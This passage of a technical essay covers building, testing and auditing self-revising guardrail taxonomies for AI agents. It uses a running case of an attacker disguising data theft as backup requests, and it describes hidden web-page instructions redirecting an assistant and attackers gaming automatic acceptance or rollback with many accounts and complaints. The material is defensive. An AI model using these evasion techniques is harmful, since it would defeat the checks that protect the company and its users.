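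The churn figures depend on how similar two names must be to count as a match. For Fable 5 on 100 records, churn ranged from 0.36 under a loose rule to 0.81 under a strict one, but the stored taxonomy was more stable under every rule. The questions also asked for top themes, in two cases the top three or top five, so a theme that slipped from fifth to sixth counted as lost. A complete taxonomy might vary less.

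Bagal and colleagues warn that rebuilding the stored taxonomy could bring the instability back. Regular rebuilds in guardrails such as LiSA, for example, remove the effect of order but may introduce variation between runs.

Repeated revision can reduce that variation. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a language model that builds a list of features to tell apart the reasoning of two AI models. Five separate runs produced 93 features in total, and most groups of similar features appeared in at least four runs. Many features appeared in only one or two runs during the first five updates, but the other runs found most of them later. The runs also had similar accuracy, averaging 97.2%. They probably converged partly because the task had an objective right answer, which safety labeling often lacks.

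The method used to build a taxonomy also affects how stable it is. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) compares two methods on software-engineering data. CLIMB groups cases by similarity before a language model names the groups, while TnT-LLM has the model write and revise the categories throughout. In five repeated runs on one dataset, CLIMB produced the same number of categories every time with four of the five models. With TnT-LLM, the number varied between runs for all five models, by 14% to 29% of the size of a taxonomy written by experts.

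The score compared each run with the experts' taxonomy rather than with the other runs, so two quite different results could get the same score. CLIMB's stability also didn't make its categories better. On another dataset it created both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the models that applied the taxonomy split the same kind of failure between the two categories.

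### A stable taxonomy can still be wrong

Unstable categories are a warning sign, but choosing the number of categories that gives the most stable result can mislead. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) showed why in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, calls this method a popular way to choose the number of clusters.

A clustering algorithm looks for the grouping that minimises some measure, such as the average distance between cases and the centre of their group. With enough data, the result is stable unless several groupings tie for the lowest value. Ties depend on the symmetry of the data, which may have nothing to do with the right number of groups. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) summarises the consequence for k-means, a standard clustering method: stability can reveal too many groups, but a grouping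 with too few is usually stable as well.

Suppose the office assistant handles payroll files, invoices and source code, and payroll requests are worded much like invoice requests. A program told to make two clusters would group payroll files with invoices in every rebuild. The clusters would be stable, but the company needs to block most payroll files and allow most invoices. At the extreme, a taxonomy with a single leaf is always stable because cases have no other leaf to move to.

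The proof covers clustering with large samples, so it applies directly to guardrails that propose leaves by clustering. It is only an analogy for categories that a language model writes, but the same problem can arise there. A model that strongly tends to group requests by topic will do so in every run, whether or not the topic determines the right verdict.

Stability is therefore better used to choose among taxonomies that work about equally well. Bertsimas and Digalakis build many trees from samples of the older data and many more from all the data. For each newer tree, they calculate its average distance from the older ones and its accuracy on held-out cases. They discard every newer tree that another matches or beats on both measures, then choose among the rest. One of their rules is to pick the most stable tree that meets a minimum accuracy, such as 99% of the best tree's.

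Across the six medical datasets, the most stable of the remaining trees were on average 38% closer to the older trees than the most accurate ones were, but their AUC was 4.6% lower. AUC is the chance that a tree ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A loss that large could be unacceptable in a guardrail, so the minimum accuracy matters. The team should also set a separate limit on missed cases for each severe harm, because an overall score can hide those misses.

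Both this method and Keep-Regrow penalize every change, and their developers tested them on batches drawn at random from the same data. The loss in accuracy could be much larger when the threats have changed. A confirmed new harm should therefore get its leaf immediately, even if that exceeds the month's limit on edits, but the limits should still apply to the rest of the tree.

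## Test a revision on fresh cases and release it in stages

A revision can be wrong even when a limit on edits keeps it small. Testing a revision on the cases that prompted it can't show whether it is right, because the program chose the wording to fit those cases. The office assistant's backup split, for example, did no better than guessing on the next 120 cases.

### Keep each campaign on one side of the partition

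Before anyone drafts a change, a team can divide its cases into a discovery pool, which supplies the errors that prompt the change, and a validation pool, which tests it. If the team divides the 120 messages at random, about 15 of the attacker's 30 backup requests land in each pool of 60. A rule that blocks every mention of a backup and allows the rest is right on about 45 of the 60 validation cases, the same 75% as in the discovery pool, so it passes.

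Now suppose the whole campaign goes into the discovery pool. The validation pool contains 60 of the other 90 cases, about 20 to block and 40 to allow. None of them mentions a backup, so the rule changes no verdicts. Near-duplicates from different senders also need to stay in the same pool, since a rule fitted to one copy will succeed on the other.

The backup rule would pass a test that only checked for harm, because it changes no verdicts in the validation pool. The damage comes later, when the rule blocks legitimate backups. A split should be accepted only if it brings an improvement, since it makes the taxonomy more complex, while a merge makes the taxonomy simpler and is acceptable if little is lost.

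*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a tolerance of this kind for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. Its test accepts an update if the evidence shows that the update is not worse by more than a set amount. Suppose a merge changes 5% of verdicts without making the guardrail less accurate. The team would need about 770 cases for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that any loss of accuracy is below 2 percentage points.

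### How Uber tests and releases a revision

In Uber's Persona Guardrail, each agent has four written lists: allowed and blocked intents for requests, and the same for replies. The live guardrail uses a frozen copy of these lists, called a snapshot, so later edits don't affect it. Pal and colleagues describe the following procedure for changing them:

1. The team divides examples into a discovery pool and held-out validation pools. It keeps related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from one campaign together, and limits how many examples come from each source.
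2. A program called the proposer groups the errors in the discovery pool and edits a new draft. It can't change labels, approve its own draft or alter the live policy.
3. The draft must meet preset thresholds on three held-out pools. The golden pool contains clear-cut cases and guards against losing ground on them. The adversarial pool contains prompt injections, jailbreaks and difficult boundary cases, and the production pool is a sample of live traffic.
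4. A person independently reviews and approves the draft.
5. The draft runs in shadow mode, which means that it judges a sample of live traffic without affecting what users see. The team examines the cases where it disagrees with the live policy.
6. The draft then makes real decisions in a limited rollout before it replaces the live policy. If results get worse, the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

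The thresholds cover security, usefulness, reliability and speed, but Pal and colleagues don't publish the threshold values. Separate thresholds for each pool prevent a gain in one pool from hiding a loss in another. A draft that rejects more off-topic questions in ordinary traffic could raise the overall score while letting more jailbreaks through.

The production pool also needs labels. A stronger model labels each interaction using the written lists, without access to the guardrail's verdict. People then decide the final label for the cases where the two models disagree and for a sample of those where the models agree. Without that sample, the team would miss errors that both models make.

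Shadow running saves reviewers time because they only need to judge the requests on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the live and draft versions of the office assistant's guardrail judge the same 1,000 requests and disagree on 40. The other 960 don't affect which version is more accurate. If the draft is right on 28 of the 40 and the live version on 12, the draft is 1.6 percentage points more accurate on this traffic. Two equally accurate versions would produce a result at least this favourable to the draft only 0.8% of the time. The reviewers shouldn't know which version gave which verdict.

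A limited rollout affects few people and shows how they react to a block, which shadow running can't do. An employee might give up, or might reword the request until it passes. The rollout works best if the team assigns whole accounts to the new version, so that nobody gets different verdicts on the same request. To be able to roll back, the team should save the model version and any score thresholds along with the written rules, because the same rule can produce different verdicts under another model.

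### Whether Uber's gains carry over to new cases

To test the rewording, Pal and colleagues divided their benchmark into three disjoint parts. They scored the original lists on the first part and a reworded version on the second, then used the reworded version's errors to write a third version, which they scored on the third part.

| Version | Scored on | Accuracy | False-allow rate | False-block rate | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught |
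|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Part 1 | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% | 95.8% | 81.2% |
| First rewording | Part 2 | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| Second rewording | Part 3 | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |

The first rewording clearly helped on unseen cases, where the share of out-of-scope messages caught rose by 12.7 percentage points. The earlier gain, measured on the same messages the team used for tuning, was smaller at 10.2 points, so tuning doesn't seem to have inflated it.

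The second rewording is harder to judge because each version was tested on different cases. If the parts were equal thirds of the 2,000 messages in the main evaluation, each had about 667. The final 0.6-point rise in accuracy is then smaller than its standard error of 1 point. False allows fell from about 17 to 9 (1.6 standard errors), and false blocks rose from about 9 to 13 (0.9 standard errors). All three changes could be due to chance, or the third part could have been easier. Scoring both rewordings on the third part would have given a much better comparison.

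The three parts may also be too similar. Of the 500 attack messages in the evaluation, 402 came from templates with interchangeable details, such as which of nine addresses to send stolen data to. A random partition puts messages from the same template in all three parts, so a wording that handles the template in one part will probably handle it in the others. This mainly weakens the evidence on attacks, because the out-of-scope messages, where the gain was larger, did not come from those templates.

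Exact copies are also a concern because only 1,725 of the benchmark's 2,076 purpose-written messages are unique. Many of the repeats are probably legitimate requests to one agent that the team reused as out-of-scope requests to another. These copies have different correct verdicts, so they leak less than ordinary duplicates. But a stricter test would keep all copies and all messages from one template in the same part, as Uber does with campaigns in production.

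### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives a fair score the first time a team uses it. If the team drafts another revision in response to that score, the revision depends partly on the held-out cases. After enough rounds, the revisions fit the quirks of those cases just as they would fit a discovery pool.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using coin-toss labels that no classifier could predict correctly more than 50% of the time. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes. They kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set and about 50% on fresh data.

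*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false acceptance. Choosing the best of several drafts favours one that scored well by luck. Testing in many rounds makes it more likely that some draft will pass by chance. Later drafts also adapt to earlier results on the same cases, and ordinary corrections for repeated testing don't account for that adaptation.

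Under their remedy, REUSE, the proposer learns only whether a draft passed, never its score or which cases it got wrong. The passing threshold is also strict enough to cover every sequence of past decisions that could have led to the current draft. With one draft per round and a 5% risk for the whole process, the first draft must have a p-value of at most 0.0125. By the twelfth round, after three acceptances, the limit is about one in ten million. A draft that won every disputed case would need seven wins to pass in the first round and 24 in the twelfth. The 28-to-12 result from the shadow run would pass in the first round but not in the twelfth.

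Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that repeatedly modified a forest-cover classifier over 200 rounds. Up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with 0% for REUSE. Final performance with REUSE was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. But the evaluation sets had thousands of cases, which makes strict limits much easier to meet.

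### Two older rules for reusing held-out cases

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues reveals a held-out score only when it differs noticeably from the discovery score. Applied to a guardrail, their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. It measures the draft's accuracy on the discovery pool and on the held-out pool.
2. If the difference is below a threshold with some random noise added, it reports the discovery accuracy.
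3. Otherwise, it reports the held-out accuracy plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance of the draft's true accuracy. A team can ask a very large number of questions as long as few drafts overfit, because the answer for a draft that doesn't overfit reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases.

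Thresholdout's guarantee requires far more data than a guardrail has. For twelve revisions, a budget of three, answers within 5 points and a 5% risk of failure, the published formula requires about 13 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use. In their experiment, Thresholdout prevented overfitting with looser settings and 10,000 held-out cases.

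*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler method, designed for machine-learning competitions. It stores the lowest error rate reported so far. If a new entry beats that rate by more than a fixed margin, the method reports the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. Entrants therefore get no feedback on small improvements, which may be accidental.

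Blum and Hardt prove that the reported best score stays close to the true best. The error grows only slowly with the number of entries and shrinks roughly as the cube root of the number of cases. This doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every entry. With a margin of 5 points, twelve entries and a 5% risk, their formula requires about 31,000 held-out cases to keep the error within 10 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which matters to a company with several teams.

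A second version of the Ladder sets the margin from the data, at one standard error of the difference between two entries. If the old and new revisions disagree on 20 of 200 held-out cases, the margin is about 2.2 points, so the new revision would pass if it won 13 of the 20 and lost 7. That margin is too lenient for deciding what to release. Blum and Hardt equate it to a significance level of roughly 15%, at which the chance of accepting at least one of twelve worthless revisions would be about 86% if their results were independent. A team could use the Ladder to limit what the proposer learns and a stricter test to decide what to release.

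Reusing test cases doesn't always cause serious overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting among 1,785 entries in a real photo-rating competition, although all the public scores came from the same 3,600 cases. They suggest that people who only check whether an entry scores well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. A program that reads every score and drafts hundreds of revisions is less likely to limit itself to that check.

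For most guardrails, replacing the held-out cases is simpler than either rule. A team can move used cases to the discovery pool and test the next revision on cases that arrived after it was drafted. If the team reviews five cases a week in each of 20 leaves, it will have 1,300 new cases after a quarter. That is enough for a useful test of the whole guardrail, but 65 cases per leaf allow only a rough check of each leaf. The team should run both the live and draft revisions on every new set to avoid the problem with Uber's three parts.

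Cases of severe, rare harms are too scarce to replace regularly, so they belong in the golden pool. A revision that passes there still catches known examples, but this is weak evidence that it will catch new ones.

### What an independent audit can catch

Some guardrails add executable code as well as written categories, and the code can introduce faults. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, in which a language model identifies a risk and writes a small Python program to detect it. EVOLVE merges the program with a similar existing one if it can, then runs it in an isolated environment.

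A separate auditor, also a language model, checks the program's logic and looks for ten common security weaknesses. These include letting an attacker inject commands, omitting authentication and writing sensitive information to a log. If the program fails, the auditor repairs and rechecks it up to three times, and EVOLVE discards it if it still fails.

The audit reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 44.78% to 8.20% for coding tasks with one model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tasks with another. Because the same auditor made the repairs and checked them, Yang and colleagues also had security researchers inspect samples without seeing its results. The researchers found flaws in 86 of 360 programs before repair and in 26 of 360 afterwards. The auditor missed six of those 26.

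These figures measure the safety of the code, not the accuracy of the guardrail's verdicts. One of the published programs flags any action that copies a file to a temporary folder. This rule could stop a legitimate backup job, but that fault is not one of the ten weaknesses, so an overfit rule can pass this kind of audit.

Yang and colleagues report no test without the auditor, so its effect on verdicts is unknown. They did test two other parts. Replacing the open-ended risk analysis with fixed categories lowered the F1 score from 0.91 to 0.64, and removing the merging step lowered it to 0.89. Testing the auditor would require more care because it also gives the final verdict on each request. One option is to keep the auditor for final verdicts but admit new programs unchecked.

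Another experiment shows the problem with reusing cases. Yang and colleagues froze the library of programs that EVOLVE had built from 252 records, then tested a model on those same records. The model's accuracy was 62.70% without the library and 78.17% with it. The result shows that the programs help on familiar cases, but testing whether they help on unfamiliar ones would require new records.

### Automatic acceptance and human approval

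Automatic acceptance is faster, but human approval doesn't have to add much delay. At Sangfor, staff confirm each threat before SESG automatically retrains and releases a guardrail, and human work takes up only a small part of each round. For an urgent threat, a person could approve a narrow temporary block that expires unless it passes the full tests.

How often automatic acceptance makes mistakes depends mainly on the test used. *VACE* (2026) studied agents that revise their own instructions during training and found that proposed changes can make a system worse. When Gao and colleagues accepted every update with a higher validation score, 45.59% of accepted updates were no better than the version they replaced. Their statistical test cut this to 2.78%. The experiments involved question answering and programming, so the rates may differ for guardrails, but a guardrail that accepts any revision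 with a higher score runs the same risk.

Small test sets make that risk worse. *SHE*, which revises an agent's safety prompt, rules, memory and tool policy, automatically keeps the best validated version. Its released setup develops revisions on 15 fixed tasks, so one task changes the success rate by 6.7 percentage points.

Reviewers and statistical tests catch different errors. A reviewer reading a draft can notice that a rule about backups describes the attacker's excuse rather than the theft, but needs test results to tell whether the draft will be 1 point more accurate. The reviewer should therefore see the held-out results, the wording changes, the cases that prompted the revision, and some legitimate requests that it would block.

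Automatic acceptance is also easier to manipulate. An attacker with many accounts could send harmless requests that make a broad exemption look useful, then exploit the exemption once it takes effect. A human reviewer may notice a suspicious pattern even when no single source exceeds its limit.

Keeping the wording private also helps. Pal and colleagues had language models attack their guardrail with different amounts of inside knowledge, and knowing the exact lists of allowed intents helped the attackers most. Even then, the guardrail blocked over 85% of attacks by the strongest model. Real attackers might do better, because the models refused to write attacks 17% to 71% of the time on the first attempt.

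It is safest to have programs draft revisions, run the tests and operate shadow mode, while a person approves every release. Programs can also stop a rollout when confirmed errors pass a preset limit. They shouldn't do so based on the number of complaints alone, because an attacker could file enough complaints to bring back a revision that lets the attack through.

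## Keep records that let an auditor follow each change

The person who approved a revision may have left the company by the time anyone questions it. Suppose the office assistant blocks a spreadsheet that an employee e-mailed to a private address, and the employee complains. An auditor looking into the complaint needs to know:

- which revision judged the case
- why the category exists
- what evidence supported it
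- who approved it
- what verdict the previous revision would have given

The log entry for each verdict should include the taxonomy's revision number. The record of the change that created a category should include the reason for the change, the evidence and who approved it. To find a case's verdict under the previous revision, the team has to rerun the case through that revision.

### The record of one change

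Suppose the team replaces the e-mail leaf with two leaves, one for business contacts and one for private addresses. In the original cases, this split prevented six errors. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Number 31, from revision 7 to revision 8 |
| Old category | C-014, "E-mail": a file leaves the organisation by e-mail. Allow. |
| New categories | C-022, "E-mail to a business contact": the address is on the customer or supplier register. Allow. C-023, "E-mail to a private address": any other outside address. Block. |
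| Hard case | A freelancer's private address on the supplier register belongs in C-022. |
| Reason | One rule for all e-mail let thefts to private addresses through. |
| Supporting cases | 60 e-mails, 18 to block, with case numbers; at most 4 from one source |
| Reviewer agreement | Kappa of 0.84 on 50 other cases |
| Test on later cases | 100 e-mails that arrived after the team fixed the wording. The revisions disagreed on 24; the new one was right on 18 and the old one on 6 (p = 0.011). |
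| Errors in that test | False allows: 31 of 31 before, 13 of 31 after. False blocks: 0 of 69 before, 6 of 69 after. |
| Churn | 14 of the original 120 verdicts (11.7%) |
| Software | Model version, full prompt and score thresholds |
| Approval | Name, date, material read, objections and reason for accepting the false blocks |
| Next review | Six months after release |

The approval field lists what the approver read and which objections they raised, because a name and a date prove only that somebody approved the change. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions are likewise not enough for high-risk work that people share with AI, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight.

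The team should also keep a short record of every rejected draft, so that an auditor can check the correction for repeated testing.

Each category needs a permanent identifier that the team never reuses. The identifier can stay if an edit only corrects the wording, but if the edit changes which cases belong in the category, the category should get a new identifier with a link to the old one. For example, if the team splits category C-014, that identifier no longer appears in new verdicts but still has a single meaning in every old log.

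### How Cisco revised its categories

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* shows how reusing an identifier can cause confusion. Cisco published a taxonomy of AI threats and revised it nine months later, in 2026. In the first version, OB-001 meant goal hijacking, which covered prompt injection, and OB-002 meant jailbreaks. The second version puts both under OB-001 and reuses OB-002 for a new category, agentic autonomy failures, in which agents go wrong without an identifiable outside instruction.

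Anyone who added up OB-002 incidents across the two versions would count attackers' jailbreaks together with agents' own failures. The OB-001 total would also jump because of the merge. Storing the version number beside each code prevents the OB-002 mix-up and lets analysts see that the jump in OB-001 may come from the version change.

People made this revision and explained their reasons. Cisco expects that five researchers asked to sort the hardest attacks into prompt injections and jailbreaks would disagree, and that forcing detectors to separate the two makes labels worse. The merged category keeps useful distinctions, such as the source of the input, at a lower level. Cisco doesn't report measuring the disagreement before or after the merge, so its evidence is practical experience.

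For each category, Cisco also writes a detailed specification that it calls a constitution. The constitution defines the category's scope, settles hard cases and gives examples on both sides of the boundary with neighbouring categories. For example, goal drift means an agent adopts a materially different objective with no identifiable external instruction. If a user, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the new objective, the case counts as goal hijacking.

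That boundary is clearly defined, but applying it depends on what the logs contain. Suppose hidden text on a web page redirects the office assistant, and the log omits the page. A reviewer will find no outside instruction and label the case goal drift. If the company later starts saving web pages, reviewers will label similar cases goal hijacking, although neither the agents nor the attackers have changed. The team should therefore record changes to its logging as well as to its definitions.

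Under a Cisco rule, a case may lose its outcome-based label if someone fully reverses the damage an agent did, but the unauthorised action stays in the audit logs. A guardrail team can do the same by adding corrections to old records instead of overwriting them.

### Replay the same cases through both revisions

A replay runs a fixed set of stored cases through the old and new revisions and lists every case whose category or verdict changes. The team should run the replay before release, because nobody can run the old revision if the supplier later withdraws the model.

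To replay a case, the team needs a frozen snapshot of the written lists, like the one Pal and colleagues use, as well as the software details in the change record and everything the guardrail received with each request. When the case is a long series of agent actions, the replay is reliable only up to the first step where the revisions disagree. For example, if one revision would have blocked the third action, the agent might never have taken the recorded fourth action.

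With an ordinary decision tree, an auditor could work out both verdicts by reading the two trees. Simmons and colleagues had that kind of audit in mind when they made Keep-Regrow count changed nodes. Reading the rules isn't enough for a guardrail that runs on a language model, because the model can apply the same rule differently from one run to the next. Putting the full definition in every prompt doesn't guarantee the same verdict every time, even though, as Cisco points out, a frontier model can apply a full definition to every decision, unlike a human annotator.

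Repeated runs separate this variation from the effect of the revision. Suppose the old revision blocks a case with probability p and the new one with probability q, and the runs are independent. Two runs of the old revision disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new one with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average disagreement within revisions from the disagreement between them leaves

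p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

A case that goes from never blocked to always blocked therefore adds 1 to the total, while a case that goes from 40% to 60% adds only 0.04.

Suppose the team replays 1,000 cases twice through each revision. The two runs of the old revision differ on 30 cases and the two runs of the new one differ on 34, an average of 32. Runs of different revisions differ on 75 cases on average. The revision therefore accounts for about 43 of those differences, or 4.3% of all cases. Without the repeated runs, an auditor would attribute all 75 to the new wording.

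The answer to a single complaint may also be a probability. If the previous revision allows the employee's spreadsheet in seven runs out of ten, the auditor should report that rate.

### Keep statistics comparable when categories change

Health statisticians face the same problem whenever they revise the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for deaths from 1999 onwards, which increased the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000. To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, compared the codes that 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 received under both revisions. For each cause of death, they calculated

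comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision.

Multiplying an old figure by this ratio estimates what the count would have been under the new revision. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, an apparent drop of 30.7%. But the ratio for this category was 0.6982, because ICD-10 more often attributes such deaths to the illness that led to the pneumonia. The adjusted 1998 figure is 64,144, so the real drop was 0.7%.

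A guardrail's monthly report can mislead in the same way. Suppose revision 8 also moves e-mails that contain a sharing link from the office assistant's e-mail leaf to its sharing-link leaf. The company recorded 200 attempted thefts by sharing link in October under revision 7 and 290 in November under revision 8, an apparent rise of 45%.

To check the rise, the team takes a random 400 of October's 800 attempted thefts and sorts them under both revisions:

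| | Revision 8: sharing link | Revision 8: another leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 7: sharing link | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Revision 7: another leaf | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 145 | 255 | 400 |

The comparability ratio is 145/100 = 1.45. October's adjusted total is 200 × 1.45 = 290, the same as November's, so the whole apparent rise comes from the new boundary.

The ratio is itself an estimate. If S sampled cases stay in the category, L leave it and G join it, the standard error of the ratio C is approximately

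√(S(C − 1)² + LC² + G) / (S + L).

The standard error here is 0.089, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.28 to 1.62. Even before allowing for ordinary variation between months, the change from October to November could therefore be anything from a fall of 11% to a rise of 14%, so the sample rules out a rise of 45% but not a smaller one of, say, 10%.

If the guardrail assigns the categories, the team can rerun all 800 October cases instead of a sample. The ratio is most useful when people have to sort the cases, or when the company has kept only the totals and a sample of the old ones.

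A category's contents can change even when its ratio is 1. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both ICD revisions, but the standard error they give implies that roughly 220 deaths left the category and about as many joined it. The team should therefore keep the full table of moves as well as the ratio.

Ratios also go out of date. Alzheimer's disease had a ratio of 1.55, and about 95% of the increase came from deaths that ICD-9 had classified as presenile dementia. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths classified as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those classified as Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725, so the right ratio for 1998 was probably at least 1.69. Similarly, if e-mails with sharing links become more common, October's ratio will be too low for later months.

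A ratio for the whole population may not suit a part of it either. In *Comparability ratio*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cautions against applying its ratios to separate age, race or sex groups, because the groups may die of different causes. Sales and IT departments that use an office assistant may likewise have different mixes of thefts, so each might need its own sample.

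The comparison can leave out cases that are hard to process. The coding software rejected about 20% of the 1996 death records, and people had coded only a small fraction of the rejects by hand when the preliminary study came out. Anderson and colleagues thought serious bias was unlikely for most causes of death, but they withheld the ratios for causes with too little data. A guardrail team should report how many cases failed to replay and review a sample of them.

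Frequent revisions also make long-term comparisons less precise. The ratio of 1.45 has a relative standard error of about 6%. If the boundary changed every month and the team multiplied twelve such ratios, the relative error would grow to about 21%, assuming the errors were independent. Sorting one sample under both this year's and last year's revisions is better because it avoids multiplying the ratios. A new harm with no earlier counterpart has no ratio, so its series should start at the revision that introduced it.

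### What the law asks for

The European Union and the United States both have rules or guidance for AI systems that change after release, but regulators did not write them for guardrail taxonomies. They apply to certain uses of AI, and most office assistants would fall outside both.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, links these duties to logs of individual outputs, dataset identifiers, and run identifiers that let a team reconstruct how it produced a model. A guardrail team would also need to log the taxonomy revision.

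The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies these duties from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether a year of small taxonomy revisions would count as significant, so a provider would need records of their combined effect.

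Article 43(4) of the Act also lets a high-risk system keep learning after release without a new conformity assessment if its developer specified the changes in the first assessment and in the technical documentation. The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for comparing a revision with one from a year earlier.

Since 2 December 2026, a separate European Union ban has applied to certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The regulation's introductory text lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards, which should demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider that relied on a self-refining guardrail for this purpose would need test results for the current revision as well as the first one.

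The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The agency recommends in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing submission for each one. Some modifications still require a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Manufacturers can follow the FDA's recommendations or use another approach that meets the law.

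A guardrail team could adopt the same structure voluntarily. Its plan might let a program propose new leaves below fixed upper categories, and set the tests, the limit on churn and the conditions for a rollback. A new upper category or a change in company policy would fall outside the plan and need a full review. However, the FDA asks for specific planned changes, whereas a self-refining taxonomy exists partly to deal with harms nobody has foreseen. The team can specify in advance what kinds of change it will allow and how it will test them, but it can't list the future categories.
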